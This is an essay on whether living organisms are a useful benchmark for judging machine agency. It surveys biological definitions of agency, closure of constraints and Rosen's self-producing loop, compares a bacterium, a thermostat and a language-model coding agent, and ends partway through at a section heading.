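# Whether biological intelligence is a useful benchmark for understanding the limits of machine agency

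## What the question asks and the terms it needs

Agency is the capacity to act toward goals. People have it, and many biologists extend the word to animals, plants and single cells, though others object to using it so broadly. Software companies now use "AI agent" to mean a program that takes a task from a user, works out the steps and carries them out itself. Biologists, philosophers and computer scientists disagree about whether such programs are agents in the sense that a cell or a person is, and about what the answer implies for what machines will ever be able to do. One side argues that living things must be the benchmark because they are the only agents anyone is sure of.

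### The biology-first claim

The full form of this position, here called the biology-first claim, is that we should judge machine agency only after we understand biological intelligence, and that we should reach that understanding without modelling living things on machines.

In *Could Machines Develop Autonomous Agency?*, the Tufts University biologists Soto and Sonnenschein (2025) write that only living things display agency in nature, so anyone who wonders whether a machine could have it must first ask how the simplest organisms come by it. They also object to the terms modern biologists use to describe those organisms. Molecular biologists borrowed "information", "program" and "signal" from mathematics and computing. In the paper's account, biologists came to treat these metaphors as real entities, and adopted the split between software and hardware along with them. Soto and Sonnenschein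 deny that a cell has any such split.

The argument predates the AI agents it now bears on. Hossaini (2025) recounts in his editorial to the special issue *What AI Can Learn from Biology* that a fellow of the London think tank RUSI asked him in 2016 to consider whether AI might become hostile. He answered with an article about agency. Four biologists, including Soto and Sonnenschein, responded, and the *RUSI Journal* printed the exchange in 2019.

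The first half of the claim has wider support than the second. In *Organisms as Agents of Evolution* (2023), the science writer Philip Ball left open whether engineers can design true agency into a machine, and wrote that we need to understand better where agency resides to assess the prospects. He also suggested, in Quanta Magazine's *Is Life Just Different?*, that a proper theory of agency might show what a genuine artificial agent would need. *Bounded Alignment* (2025), a work of AI safety research, similarly calls for expectations and safety metrics for artificial general intelligence (AGI, a machine with the breadth of human intelligence) that draw much more on animals, especially humans.

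*The Computational Primitives of Adaptation* (2026) accepts the first half and rejects the second outright. It argues that engineers should learn from biology by studying the computations that adaptive existence requires, and that the living machinery that evolved to perform those computations is only one way to carry them out.

### Why the machine description matters

Suppose a biologist describes a bacterium as a device that reads inputs, runs a genetic program and produces outputs. The same description fits a laptop, so a biologist who uses it to compare the two can find only differences of degree, such as speed, size or the number of internal states, and would miss any difference in kind.

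Birhane (2022), in *Automating Ambiguity*, finds this circle in the way people talk about themselves. She argues that we can presume to build machines like us only once we see ourselves as machines, and from then on the likeness seems obvious. According to Baria and Cross (2021), in *The brain is a computer is a brain*, the metaphor linking brains and computers, unlike most metaphors, goes in both directions. Neuroscientists debate whether the brain is a computer, while technologists explain computers to the public as brains. The word "computer" originally meant a person who performed calculations.

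A comparison set up in this way is circular, so it can't show whether organisms and machines differ in kind, and it leaves open whether organisms are in fact machines. A biologist who defines organisms by whatever machines lack makes the opposite mistake, because the conclusion that machines lack it is already contained in the definition.

The ban on machine descriptions can therefore be read in two ways. The modest reading rules out only building the machine model (the description of an organism as a designed mechanism or a computer running a program) into the terms of the comparison. The strong reading is that the model is false of living things. Johannes Jaeger, a biologist and philosopher in Vienna, holds both. In Brain Inspired's *Agency and the Cyborg Myth* (2026), a podcast interview, he says that computational models are a good tool but a bad worldview, and that no formal model of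 a living system can ever be complete. The biologist Michael Levin would accept neither reading as it stands. In Noema's *Living Things Are Not Machines (Also, They Totally Are)*, he rejects the belief that we can objectively and uniquely determine what a thing is, and says that different contexts call for different views of how much mind or mechanism we are dealing with. The modest reading is enough to motivate the biology-first claim, while the strong one needs a separate argument.

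### Criterion, yardstick and limit

"Benchmark" can mean several things here, and much of the confusion in this debate comes from sliding between them.

A benchmark can be a criterion for what counts as an agent at all. Soto and Sonnenschein use biology this way. They hold that only cells can express minimal agency, and they exclude viruses, which can do nothing functional without a host cell.

A benchmark can also be a scale for comparing how capable different agents are. In *Agency in Humans and AI*, Chai and Railton (2026), a computer scientist and a philosopher at the University of Michigan, list seven capacities: representation, goal-directedness, expectation, decision-making, planning and self-monitoring, learning, and autonomy. Each comes in degrees, so an agent has a profile across the seven rather than a pass or a fail. They compare a sponge larva, which swims toward light, dodges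 immediate threats and finds a place on the reef to anchor, with a robot vacuum cleaner that learns a map of the room and switches itself on when dust builds up. Being alive does not raise the larva's profile. Both profiles are low, and Chai and Railton see little reason to deny that either is an agent.

Finally, researchers can use biology to infer limits on what machines can do. In *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, Jaeger (2023) concludes from the way organisms build and maintain themselves that no purely algorithmic system can have true agency, even inside a robot body, and that algorithms will not surpass people in general intelligence.

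These uses are independent. A microbiologist might say that only things that keep themselves alive are agents, so a program that repairs software is not one. She can consistently also think that bacteria are a hopeless measure of programming skill, and expect the program to outdo every human programmer. To derive a limit on what machines can do from her criterion, she would also have to show that some particular task requires agency in her sense. Much of the real disagreement is about that premise, which people on both sides often leave unstated.

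Published positions differ in the same way. Denis Noble and Ray Noble, two of the biologists who answered Hossaini, accept a biological criterion but no absolute limit. In *Could Artificial Intelligence (AI) Become a Responsible Agent*, they argue that algorithms cannot be responsible agents because they do not harness chance as organisms do, at every level from ion channels to social life, but that a machine that reproduced this use of chance could be one. Jaeger's limit applies only to algorithms running on computers of the present kind. He predicts that AGI, if it ever arrives, will come out of a biological laboratory, and in the *Brain Inspired* interview he grants that someone might one day build a device of a radically different design that has judgment of its own.

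### Starting from people or starting from life

"Biological intelligence" is ambiguous as well. *Bounded Alignment* uses the term for the intelligence of animals, above all humans, whereas Soto and Sonnenschein begin with the cell. In *The biogenic approach to cognition*, the philosopher Pamela Lyon (2006) named these two starting points. An anthropogenic approach takes human cognition as the paradigm and works down to a general concept, while a biogenic approach starts with the facts of biology and works up to the human case.

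The distinction concerns method, so an investigator can start from bacteria without believing that only living things have minds. Lyon and Keijzer, in *The Human Stain*, set aside the question of whether engineers could build a machine that does what living things do. They acknowledge that human cognition is the one example everyone accepts, and that we have words like "memory" and "perception" because we needed them to make sense of our own experience. They favor the biogenic approach partly because biologists made their great advances of the twentieth century by studying simple organisms such as bacteria, yeast and fruit flies, while psychologists concentrated on a single, very complicated species. Under this approach, human beings remain a valuable source of data but are no longer the benchmark.

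Lyon and Keijzer also count the computer model of the mind as an approach that starts from humans, even though the theory claims to be indifferent to what a mind is made of. Alan Turing designed his abstract machine in 1936 to mechanise what human clerks did when they calculated by rule. Early AI researchers then tested their programs on human tasks such as translation, chess-like games and ordering food in a restaurant. If Lyon and Keijzer are right, a biologist who describes a cell as a computer is indirectly describing it as a clerk doing sums. This is a reason to join the two halves of the biology-first claim, since the machine model brings a human starting point into the study of cells.

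In *A Hermeneutical Back-and-Forth Between Different Approaches to Agency*, Stankozi (2023) argues that each starting point biases judgments about agency in a predictable direction. Starting from humans tends to set the bar too high, because it leads people to look for conscious intentions. Starting from biology tends to set it too low, because any organism looks impressive next to dead matter. She compares this to judging a child, who seems immature beside an adult and capable beside an infant. Since both comparisons help, she recommends moving deliberately between the approaches. She discusses only organisms, but the choice of starting point matters at least as much for machines.

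*Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon* (2025) uses a human-first definition, in which an agent has to model the world, compare the consequences of alternative actions and select the one that best advances its goals. The paper accepts that other fields may need other concepts, and describes its own as closest to what AI researchers call a utility-based agent. Some computer programs could meet this definition, but a bacterium presumably could not. Soto and Sonnenschein's criterion gives the opposite result in both cases. So we can't compare a machine with biological intelligence until we specify which organisms and which of their features we mean.

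### How the machines work

A large language model is a neural network that has learned from huge amounts of text to predict what comes next, and on its own it only produces more text. To make it an agent, engineers wrap it in ordinary code, which van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) call the harness in *Agentic Large Language Models*. The harness gives the model a task, runs the commands the model writes, such as a web search or a piece of code, returns the results and prompts it for the next step, repeating this until the task is done. It can also store notes for the model between steps. Reinforcement learning, by contrast, changes a system's behaviour by rewarding outcomes. The system makes many attempts, a person or an automatic check scores them, and the training procedure adjusts the network to make the kinds of action that led to high scores more likely. AlphaZero, a DeepMind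 program, learned to play chess and Go at championship level this way by playing against itself, and Chai and Railton report that its developers found it played better as they took human input away. Developers now train language models with rewards too, for instance for code that passes its tests. At the end of 2026, the best language-model agents can take on programming work that would take a professional a day or more, and they often complete it without help. They also browse the web, work alongside other agents and assist people in medicine, logistics and finance.

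### Three cases

The first case is a cell of *Escherichia coli*, a gut bacterium, swimming up a sugar gradient. When its rotating filaments, called flagella, turn one way, it swims roughly straight, and when they turn the other way, it tumbles and sets off in a new direction. The cell is too small to steer by comparing the sugar at its two ends, so it compares the sugar around it now with the sugar a few seconds ago and tumbles less often while the concentration is rising. Bechtel and Bich (2021), in *Grounding cognition*, describe the receptors and proteins that control this switch. The system works across five orders of magnitude of concentration and also responds to the cell's own energy level. Individual bacteria carry different numbers of receptors, so they differ in when they swim on and when they tumble. Swimming also helps supply the energy and conditions for building the receptors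 and proteins that control it.

A thermostat makes a useful contrast because it, too, senses, compares and corrects. It measures a room's temperature, checks it against a setting and switches the heating on or off. Philosophers have long applied Daniel Dennett's intentional stance to it, which treats a system as having beliefs and desires when that helps to predict what it will do. Yet a room that stays cold is a problem for the people in it, not for the thermostat. López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026) observe in *A Matter of Time* that a flame, a hurricane, a thermostat and a cell can all show stable or recurrent behaviour, but the norms that govern their persistence have different origins. A user or designer assigns the thermostat's function.

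The last case is a language-model agent fixing software. A user reports that an online shop charges tax twice on some orders. The harness passes the report to the model, which writes a command to search the code for the tax calculation. The harness runs the search and returns the result. The model proposes a change and has the harness run the shop's tests. Two fail, so the model reads the error messages, finds a second place where the code adds tax, and tries again until every test passes. The user supplied the end goal, but the model itself formed the sub-goal of looking for a second place. Chai and Railton say the same of most present AI systems.

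By their measure, the software agent is far ahead of the bacterium in planning, and the thermostat is near the bottom, next to their own example of a motion-sensitive light switch. By Soto and Sonnenschein's criterion, only the bacterium is an agent. Neither ranking shows whether there is a bug that the software agent can never fix because it has no stake in the shop.

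## How biology defines an agent

*Defining Agency* (Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, 2009) provides the core of Soto and Sonnenschein's criterion. It defines an agent as a system that does something by itself, according to its own goals or norms, in a particular environment. Barandiaran and colleagues proposed this definition because they found most existing ones too loose. A standard AI textbook, for example, called an agent anything that can be viewed as perceiving its environment through sensors and acting on it through effectors, which leaves open what perceiving and acting are. The researchers wanted a test that an investigator could apply by looking at how a system works, without first assuming that it is an agent. They arrived at three conditions that are each necessary and together sufficient.

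### Three conditions

The individuality condition requires a system to distinguish itself from its surroundings. Observers can group almost any objects together. A desk, a lamp, a pen and a computer make up a "workplace" because it suits somebody to treat them as one thing, and the parts of a clock belong together because people use them to tell the time. Barandiaran and colleagues think an agent's boundary can't depend on an observer in this way, because the observer is an agent too. If her boundary depended on another observer, the explanation would never end, so some systems must have boundaries that don't depend on anyone else. The condition rules out a gas in a container, since the gas plays no part in making the walls that hold it. It also casts doubt on whether most robots are agents, since their parts move as one only because a designer bolted them together.

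The next condition is that the system must be the active source of what goes on between it and its environment, which the paper calls interactional asymmetry. One might try to measure this by energy, but a gliding bird spends very little of its own and is still flying somewhere. One might instead measure statistically which side influences the other more. That fails for a person diving off a cliff, because gravity and air govern nearly the whole descent, just as they do for someone who falls off by accident. The difference lies in the push at the start. Barandiaran and colleagues capture it with three equations, given here in slightly simplified notation:

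dS/dt = F(S, E; Q)

dE/dt = G(S, E; Q)

Δp = H(S) during an interval T, where p is part of Q

S is the state of the system, E is the state of the environment, and Q is the set of conditions under which they interact. The first two equations are symmetric, since S and E each change in a way that depends on both. The third equation breaks the symmetry because the system's own state changes some of those conditions, p, for a limited time. The diver uses her muscles to break contact with the rock, and can then let gravity carry her down. A cell that takes in water by passive osmosis doesn't meet this condition, because the water would move that way whatever the cell did. Nor does a kitten whose mother pulls it close to warm it, because the mother brings about the warming, even though the kitten benefits.

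Finally, an agent needs normativity, meaning that things can go well or badly for it by its own standard. The paper's example of its absence is the tremor of a person with Parkinson's disease. She is an individual and her own body produces the movement, yet we don't call the tremor an action, because it serves no goal of hers. An agent can fail at what it is doing, unlike a planet, which can't fail to obey the law of gravity. If an onlooker judges a system's behaviour by her own standards, that doesn't give the system a standard of its own.

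A bacterium swimming toward food meets all three conditions, but none of them mentions life. Barandiaran and colleagues say that life is sufficient for agency but not necessary. They suggest that self-sustaining habits or patterns of brain activity might also qualify, and hope that robots could one day show this kind of agency. Their criterion is therefore more open to machines than the one Soto and Sonnenschein build on it.

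### How a cell comes to have a standard of its own

Normativity is the hardest of the three to explain, because physics contains no goals. The usual answer in this tradition goes back to the Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela, who in the early 1970s described living things as autopoietic, or self-producing, because they continuously produce their own parts and boundary. The philosophers Álvaro Moreno and Matteo Mossio developed the idea in a 2015 book under the name "closure of constraints".

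In this account, a constraint is a structure that steers a process without being changed by it. An enzyme speeds up one reaction rather than another and comes out unchanged. A membrane admits sugar through particular channels and stops the enzymes from drifting away. Over longer periods, enzymes break down and membranes need repair, so the cell has to keep rebuilding both. In *E. coli*, sugar enters through the membrane, and enzymes break it down and capture its energy. The cell uses the energy and the fragments to build new enzymes and new membrane, and the membrane keeps enough material in one place for the reactions to continue. Each structure depends on processes that other structures steer, and in turn steers a process that others depend on. When these dependencies form a loop, the constraints are closed. The cell itself must stay open to matter and energy, because without them it would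 die and settle into chemical equilibrium.

On this account, the standard for what is good or bad for an organism comes from what it needs to keep existing. Unlike a rock, a cell falls apart if it stops working, and its own organization determines what has to happen for it to survive. Sugar is therefore good for *E. coli* and poison is bad for it, regardless of any observer. Fulda's *Naturalizing Biological Agency* quotes Moreno and Mossio's conclusion that "the maintenance of the whole organization" can count as the goal, with the organization's conditions of existence as the norm. Flames and hurricanes also sustain themselves for a while, but they have no network of parts that make one another, so on this account they have no goals.

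Self-production is not enough for agency, because an agent must also act on its surroundings. Moreno and Mossio locate agency in the constraints that regulate how the cell interacts with its surroundings. In *E. coli* these include the flagella, which the cell builds and uses to swim up a sugar gradient. The sugar then supplies energy for more building. A cell that tumbles at the wrong moments drifts into poorer water and has less energy for repairs. If this continues, its parts decay faster than it can replace them, which counts as failure even if nobody has set the cell a target.

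A bacterium doesn't always need to swim to survive, and one that can't swim may do well in a flask of sugary broth. Barandiaran and colleagues specify chemotaxis (movement along a chemical gradient) that depends on metabolism, and they leave open how to treat reflexes, which help an organism but run independently of the rest of it. *E. coli* is a mixed case because a small set of receptors and proteins does the steering, but this system also responds to the cell's energy level, as Bechtel and Bich describe. The bacterium has no information about its location and detects only a chemical signal getting stronger or weaker, so "swimming toward the sugar" is an observer's description.

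Fulda's deeper objection is that closure doesn't yield the right sort of "ought". A cell's need for sugar to survive is a fact about causes. A goal makes a different kind of demand on behaviour, because it implies that the organism would have acted differently in other circumstances to reach the same end. He adds that organisms have many goals whose failure doesn't threaten their existence. An animal that misses an insect has failed at something, but it will probably live. Barandiaran and colleagues have a partial answer to the second point. They allow norms to be stronger or weaker, and they count a tension or imbalance as a threat if correcting it averts more direct threats later. This covers the missed insect, but not goals that have nothing to do with staying alive or that work against it.

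### The thermostat and the software agent

The thermostat does not meet the individuality criterion, because a factory made its parts, a plastic case holds them together, and none of them produces or repairs any other. It does not meet the normativity criterion either, because its standard is the user's.

Whether the thermostat is an active source is less clear. By switching on the boiler, it changes the conditions under which the room gains and loses heat, much as the third equation requires. But an engineer could also treat the position of the switch as one more variable in the first two equations, which would remove the asymmetry. Barandiaran and colleagues concede that this is often the modeller's choice, and that they would like a more principled test. Their second condition is the least secure of the three, even for simple devices.

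For the language-model agent that repairs the shop's tax calculation, it is hard to say which thing would count as the individual. The trained network is a file that many users' sessions can draw on at once. The harness is a separate program, and the notes and messages about the tax bug belong to this one job. The best candidate is probably the running job, in which the model and the harness each depend on the other to continue. But the job doesn't produce the chips, the electricity or the network file it runs on, and the file stays unchanged on a disk when no job is running. Engineers also decided where the job begins and ends.

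The software agent comes closer to meeting the condition of being an active source. The model's choices about what to search, open and edit change what it encounters next. After it rewrites part of the tax calculation, for example, the same tests give different results. In this respect it looks more like the diver than the person who falls. Strictly speaking, though, the condition can't apply yet, because Barandiaran and colleagues treat individuality as a precondition for the other two conditions. In their sense, a thing without a boundary of its own can't be the source of anything.

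They state explicitly that researchers should not treat a system as a model of agency if it only satisfies norms imposed from outside, such as optimizing a function that someone else has fixed. The shop's tests are a norm of that kind, and so were the rewards used in training. The model's own sub-goals matter only because the user wants the tests to pass. Success also ends the software agent's run, because the harness stops the loop once all the tests pass, whereas a bacterium that reaches the sugar can go on living and swimming.

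An outside origin doesn't always disqualify a norm. People get many of their norms from society, and Barandiaran and colleagues accept these as the individual's own when she internalizes them and success or failure makes a difference to her. So a developer might try to give a machine norms of its own. Suppose a software agent had to earn money from repair work to rent its servers, and shut down when the money ran out. Its behaviour would then affect its own continuation, a feedback that Barandiaran and colleagues expect in any good model of agency. Their definition doesn't require metabolism, so they couldn't dismiss the system merely because it isn't alive. They would have to ask whether the need to keep running arises from the way the system is organized or is one more rule that the developer wrote.

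Some software is closer to the cell in this respect than a language-model agent. *Discovering sensorimotor agency in cellular automata using diversity search* (2025) looks for agency in patterns on a simulated grid whose squares change according to simple local rules. It defines individuality as a self-organizing structure's ability to preserve and propagate some unity in space and time. This condition is easier to meet than closure, because a pattern can hold together without building any machinery.

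### History and precariousness

Soto and Sonnenschein add that organisms are historical. An organism comes from an earlier organism and carries the history of both its own development and its lineage. A flame, by contrast, can start wherever fuel, oxygen and enough heat come together, and a chemist can study it without asking where it came from. An organism's history also changes what is possible. A physicist can specify in advance every position and momentum the parts of a mechanical system could have, but a biologist can't specify every possibility for life because evolution keeps creating new ones. For instance, when fish evolved swim bladders, bacteria gained a new place to live that nobody could have specified beforehand.

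Soto and Sonnenschein hold that the function of a living thing is inseparable from its materials. A carpenter can use a hammer made of any material hard enough for the job, but a cell depends on its particular proteins, DNA and membranes. Life is also precarious, because organisms must find food and avoid being eaten. Soto and Sonnenschein conclude that AI is unlikely to produce agents of its own, because a supposed AI agent couldn't maintain or reproduce itself or generate its own hardware. They also doubt that anyone could settle whether the machine or its maker judges the success of the machine's actions.

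Precariousness is the most important of these additions because the argument from closure to a standard depends on it. In the biological sense, a system is precarious if it is under threat of decay and exists only by continually counteracting that threat. A laptop stops when its battery runs down, and anyone can switch off a server, but these vulnerabilities don't make either machine precarious, because neither stays in existence by working against its own decay.

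The case for making history part of the criterion is weaker. Suppose chemists assembled a cell from scratch, and it then fed, repaired itself and swam toward food. It would meet all three conditions in *Defining Agency*, and Barandiaran and colleagues treat simple artificial cells as a good place to study minimal agency. Yet it would have no cellular ancestors, and neither did the first cells on Earth. History explains how today's organisms came to be organized as they are, but it's hard to see why two cells with the same organization should differ in agency because one of them had a parent. The claim about materials also needs more support. Cells can't function without their particular molecules, but that doesn't settle whether something else could be an agent without them.

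### Agency as flexible behaviour

The philosopher Denis Walsh and others start from what organisms do rather than how they are built. On this ecological account, a goal is a state that a system reliably reaches by adjusting its behaviour to circumstances. Fulda gives the example of a cheetah chasing a gazelle. If the gazelle had turned left or right, the cheetah would have followed. An amoeba hunting smaller organisms adjusts its behaviour in the same way, without a nervous system. *Stentor*, a single-celled pond organism, has several ways of avoiding an irritant and switches between them in a non-random order.

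The account's defenders define its three terms in relation to one another. The goal is the end state, the repertoire is the range of things the organism can do, and an affordance is anything in the situation that helps or hinders the organism in using its repertoire to reach the goal. Glucose has the same chemical structure everywhere, but it is food only for an organism that can digest it. A mechanical explanation of how *E. coli* swims describes how receptors and proteins turn the flagella. In an explanation based on agency, the cell swims as it does in order to get glucose, and if the glucose had been elsewhere, a different pattern of runs and tumbles would have led there. Fulda argues that the mechanical explanation omits this connection between the swimming and its goal, because reaching the sugar is incidental to it.

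This account handles the missed insect easily, since a goal no longer has to be a condition of survival. But Fulda admits that it leaves out how the organism works internally and doesn't sharply separate agents from non-agents. He proposes combining the two approaches, and compares agency to viscosity. Physicists can describe how honey, water and milk resist flowing without tracking their different molecules, and can separately explain how those molecules produce the resistance. Biologists could likewise identify agency by behaviour and then use closure of constraints to explain how organisms achieve it.

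Defining agency by behaviour makes machines harder to exclude. A guided missile follows a dodging target, and a software agent tries a different repair when the tests fail. Fulda calls missiles and thermostats purposive but denies that they are agents, because designers determined their goals. The behavioural definition doesn't include that restriction. He says a bacterium's goals are intrinsic because they are part of how it interacts with its environment, rather than because they are physically inside it. A critic could say the same of a software agent's goal while it is working. Liquids as different as honey and milk can both be viscous, so it also isn't obvious why flexible pursuit of a goal should count as agency in proteins but not in silicon. Closure may explain how organisms pursue goals flexibly without being the only way to do so. An ecological theorist who wants to exclude machines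 therefore needs a separate argument about where goals come from.

### Whether biologists need the concept at all

Both definitions assume that organisms are agents, and some biologists reject that. DiFrisco and Gawne (2025) call agency "a concept without a research program" in *Biological agency*, published in the *Journal of Evolutionary Biology*. They mainly criticize the view that organisms have a capacity for goal-directed, self-determined activity that neither mechanisms nor natural selection can explain. The biologists and philosophers they criticize include Sultan, Moczek and Walsh.

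Some critics argue that evolution and mechanism leave nothing for agency to explain. When a wound heals, biologists can trace the signals that start clotting, inflammation and the growth of new tissue, and natural selection explains why the process tends to benefit the animal. Adding that the animal has the goal of healing predicts nothing and doesn't help explain why healing sometimes goes wrong. DiFrisco and Gawne make a similar point about *E. coli*, which can switch from digesting glucose to digesting lactose. Two regulatory proteins respond to the sugars present and control the relevant genes. Switching between stable states isn't enough to show that the bacterium makes a decision, because some chemical reactions and heated fluids do it too.

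DiFrisco and Gawne also doubt that anyone can discover an organism's goals from its behaviour. Animals tend reliably toward death, but we don't say that death is their goal. Males of *Antechinus*, a genus of small marsupials, mate so frantically that their bodies break down and they die soon after the mating season ends. They argue that we can tell whether this is adaptive only by counting offspring. The example is an even bigger problem for the closure account than for the view it was meant to challenge. If the standard for an organism is keeping itself going, the male is failing badly, even though he is doing what selection shaped him to do.

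Another objection to the claim that an organism "as a whole" causes its behaviour is that experiments can't distinguish it from the claim that the organism's parts do. An experimenter tests a cause by changing it and observing what follows, but she can't change a whole cell without changing its parts. DiFrisco and Gawne regard agency as a psychological concept that belongs to humans and perhaps to some other animals with complex nervous systems. They accept that theories of closure describe real features of cells, but say these theories could do so without the word "agency".

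Defenders reply that critics misrepresent their view. Sultan told Quanta Magazine that there is nothing "spooky" in her proposal, which treats agency as the outcome of physical processes and doesn't imply desire or intention. *Agency as an Inherent Property of Living Organisms* (2024) draws on the historian Jessica Riskin to argue that scientists have excluded agency since the seventeenth century by attributing the activity of organisms either to a divine engineer or to the mechanics of their parts. If so, the exclusion comes partly from inherited habits of thought, which gives biologists a reason to reconsider agency but doesn't show that organisms have it.

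Ball answers the critics most directly in *A response to 'Biological agency'*. He argues that they make a category error by treating agency as a rival explanation, when it is a phenomenon that needs explaining. Nobody rejects the concept of photosynthesis because it consists of light absorption and electron transfers, or the concept of melting because it can be explained by hydrogen bonds. Natural selection gave animals vision, but an account of vision that left out optics and neuroscience would explain very little. Similarly, we can't predict whether a particular hare will turn left or right just from knowing that hares have adapted to flee from foxes.

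Ball is right that selection doesn't explain how the hare escapes. But DiFrisco and Gawne assign that question to the study of mechanisms, so the two sides agree more than their tone suggests. They still disagree about whether the mechanisms in a hare, an amoeba and a bacterium have enough in common to support one theory. Biologists can define photosynthesis and list its steps, but they can't yet do the same for agency. Ball himself writes in Quanta Magazine that a proper theory of this kind doesn't yet exist. One of his examples also illustrates the critics' worry. He describes a phage, a virus that infects bacteria, as pursuing its prey with a goal, just as a fox pursues a hare, but phages can't propel themselves and reach bacteria by drifting into them.

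Other positions fall in between. The philosopher Samir Okasha, also in Quanta Magazine, separates the claim that organisms are agents from the claim that they behave as if they were, and suspects that "agency" is often a fancy word for the long-known fact that organisms respond flexibly. *Agency, goal directedness, and the levels of biological organization* (Bourrat and Barron, 2026) defends talk of goals on practical grounds. Explanations that cite a goal can be shorter and need less computation than ones that spell out every step, and they can suggest hypotheses about how something works. These benefits give biologists a good reason to keep talking about goals, but no reason to object when engineers do the same, since an engineer saves just as much effort by saying that a software agent is trying to make the tests pass.

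### What is left of the criterion

If the critics are right that agency is a psychological concept, then bacteria are not agents, and machines have to be compared with people instead of cells. DiFrisco told Quanta Magazine that claims about organisms devising their own goals are untestable unless the organisms can report on their mental states. Unlike *E. coli*, a language-model agent can answer when someone asks what it is trying to do. That answer may not report a mental state, so answering alone doesn't meet DiFrisco's condition. Still, rejecting biological agency can leave the machine a more serious candidate for agency than the bacterium.

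The critics hold that natural selection accounts for whatever goals simple organisms have. Training a machine by reward also keeps some tendencies and removes others according to their results, so anyone who thinks natural selection is enough to produce goals must explain why training isn't. One possible reason is that the trainer chose the reward, whereas nobody chose what would help bacteria reproduce.

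The neuroscientist Kevin Mitchell holds that all living organisms can act as causes in their own right, but in Quanta Magazine he warned against definitions that sort things into agents and non-agents. His colleague Henry Potter would prefer empirical indicators that measure different dimensions of agency. Researchers would then use the biological benchmark to measure a machine's agency rather than to decide whether it is an agent.

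Both sides of the dispute accept closure of constraints as a description of cells, which make and repair their own parts. Present AI systems don't, and a biologist may still reserve the word "agent" for things that do. Jaeger uses an argument about algorithms to try to connect self-production with particular abilities that machines would then lack.

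## Whether living things can be understood without the machine model

Closure of constraints describes how a cell maintains itself, but an engineer could accept every detail and conclude that a cell is an unusual, self-repairing machine. To rule that out, defenders of the biology-first claim need the strong reading of the ban on the machine model, under which the model is false of living things.

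In *Organisms ≠ Machines*, Nicholson (2013) argues for that reading. He traces the model to Descartes, who held that we can make sense of organisms only by conceiving of them as machines. Biologists have since compared organisms to the leading machine of each age, first the clock, then the steam engine, the chemical factory, and the computer. Nicholson grants that the comparison has a basis, since organisms and machines are both bounded physical systems that turn energy into work, have differentiated parts, and operate toward ends. But he thinks this last similarity hides the most important difference between them.

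### Whose ends the parts serve

A machine works toward an end that belongs to its maker or user, whereas an organism works to maintain its own organization. Nicholson calls these extrinsic and intrinsic purposiveness. In an example he borrows from the philosopher Peter McLaughlin, an elephant's heart pumps blood for the good of the elephant, while the pump in an air conditioner moves coolant for the good of the air conditioner, which is good for its owner. So the air conditioner as a whole has a function, but the elephant as a whole does not. Farmers use animals, but Nicholson treats that as an extra function that people impose on a creature with its own ends.

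Most of his other contrasts follow from this one. A machine's parts exist before the machine and keep their properties outside it, whereas an organism's parts develop within the organism and depend on it. His most striking evidence comes from experiments in the 1940s on newts with abnormal numbers of chromosome sets. Newts with more sets have larger but fewer cells. In an ordinary newt embryo, three to five cells surround the duct of the early kidney. In an embryo with five sets of chromosomes, one to three cells stretch around the duct, which keeps its overall size and thickness.

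That result is evidence against any model in which fixed parts determine the size of the whole, as they do in a clock, but not against every kind of machine. A bricklayer building to a target diameter would also use fewer bricks if they were bigger, and an automatic system that measured the duct as it grew could do the same.

If synthetic biologists built a living system from scratch and it then maintained and regenerated itself, Nicholson would count its purposes as intrinsic despite its artificial origin. His distinction therefore concerns how a thing is organized, and present computers clearly fall on the machine side. That leaves open what those computers can do, because having a purpose set by someone else doesn't limit a machine's capacity.

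### Rosen's loop

The theoretical biologist Robert Rosen gave mutual production a mathematical form, most famously in his 1991 book *Life Itself*. Mossio, Longo and Stewart set out his reasoning step by step in *A computable expression of closure to efficient causation* (2009). Rosen started from two of Aristotle's kinds of cause. When a baker turns flour into bread, the flour is the material cause and the baker is the efficient cause. In mathematical terms, if b = f(a), a is the material cause of b and the function f is the efficient cause.

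For a cell, let f be metabolism, roughly the enzymes and the membrane that keeps them together. It turns nutrients and energy, A, into the cell's network of chemical products, B. Enzymes wear out, so something has to make f as well. Rosen called this repair, Φ, and it makes f out of B. But then something has to make Φ, and something else has to make that, without end. Rosen stopped the regress by giving the job of making Φ to B, which the cell already produces:

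B = f(A)

f = Φ(B)

Φ = B(f)

Every efficient cause in the system is now also one of its products. Rosen called this closure to efficient causation and considered it the defining property of life. A car factory lacks it, because its welding robots come from another factory.

The equations don't prove that real cells are closed in this way. *An applied mathematician's perspective on Rosennean Complexity* (2017) treats closure as a hypothesis for biologists to test on particular organisms. The third equation is also hard to match to biochemistry. Mossio and colleagues associate Φ with nucleic acids such as DNA, and point out that cells need enzymes to make nucleic acids but don't make them out of enzymes. *A biochemically-realisable relational model of the self-manufacturing cell* (2021) describes a more realistic loop. Enzymes carry out the cell's chemistry, the fluid inside the cell allows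 new protein chains to fold into working enzymes and transporters, and transporters in the membrane keep that fluid at the right composition.

In *Closure to Efficient Causation, Computability and Artificial Life*, Cárdenas, Letelier and colleagues (2010) describe the basic idea that an organism must generate its own catalysts as uncontroversial. Rosen's corollary, that organisms are not mechanisms and no computer can simulate them, is controversial. He argued that a computable model must count each appearance of a component as a separate state, so the loop of catalysts becomes an endless chain and the computation never finishes.

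Mossio and colleagues answer him with a construction. Write fA for "f applied to A". Substituting the first and third equations into the second leaves a single equation:

f = ((fA)f)(fA)

Programmers write definitions with f on both sides whenever they write a recursive function, which is one that calls itself. Lambda calculus, a formal language that can express anything a computer can calculate, has a standard operator that produces an f satisfying the equation. A programmer could implement the loop as one program that writes a second, which writes a third, which writes the first. The loop would still be a program even if it ran forever.

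They concede to Rosen, though, that only the reading head acts on anything in Turing's abstract computer, and that no computer people have built produces its own reading head. The three programs would write one another, but they would all run on a chip from a factory, so a programmer can simulate the loop without making the computer itself closed.

Rosen's defenders dispute such refutations. *Closing the Loop* (2024) says that critics have often misread him, and notes that he never used the word "computable" in his 1991 book. But it also discusses a proposal that a set of automata exchanging information might model an organism even if a single automaton can't, and such a model would still be computational. Korbak (2023), in *Self-organisation, (M, R)–systems and enactive cognitive science*, criticizes Rosen's argument for assuming that one can model living systems without regard to change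 over time or to what they are made of. Soto and Sonnenschein insist that history and materials are essential to organisms, so they could not adopt his proof without giving up part of their own account.

Closure distinguishes cells from existing computers by what produces and maintains them, but it doesn't identify a calculation that cells can perform and computers can't. Mossio and colleagues suspect that a complete model of life may not be computable for other reasons, such as chaotic dynamics or interactions between levels of organization, but they acknowledge that nobody has a formal argument for this.

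### Hardware and software in a cell

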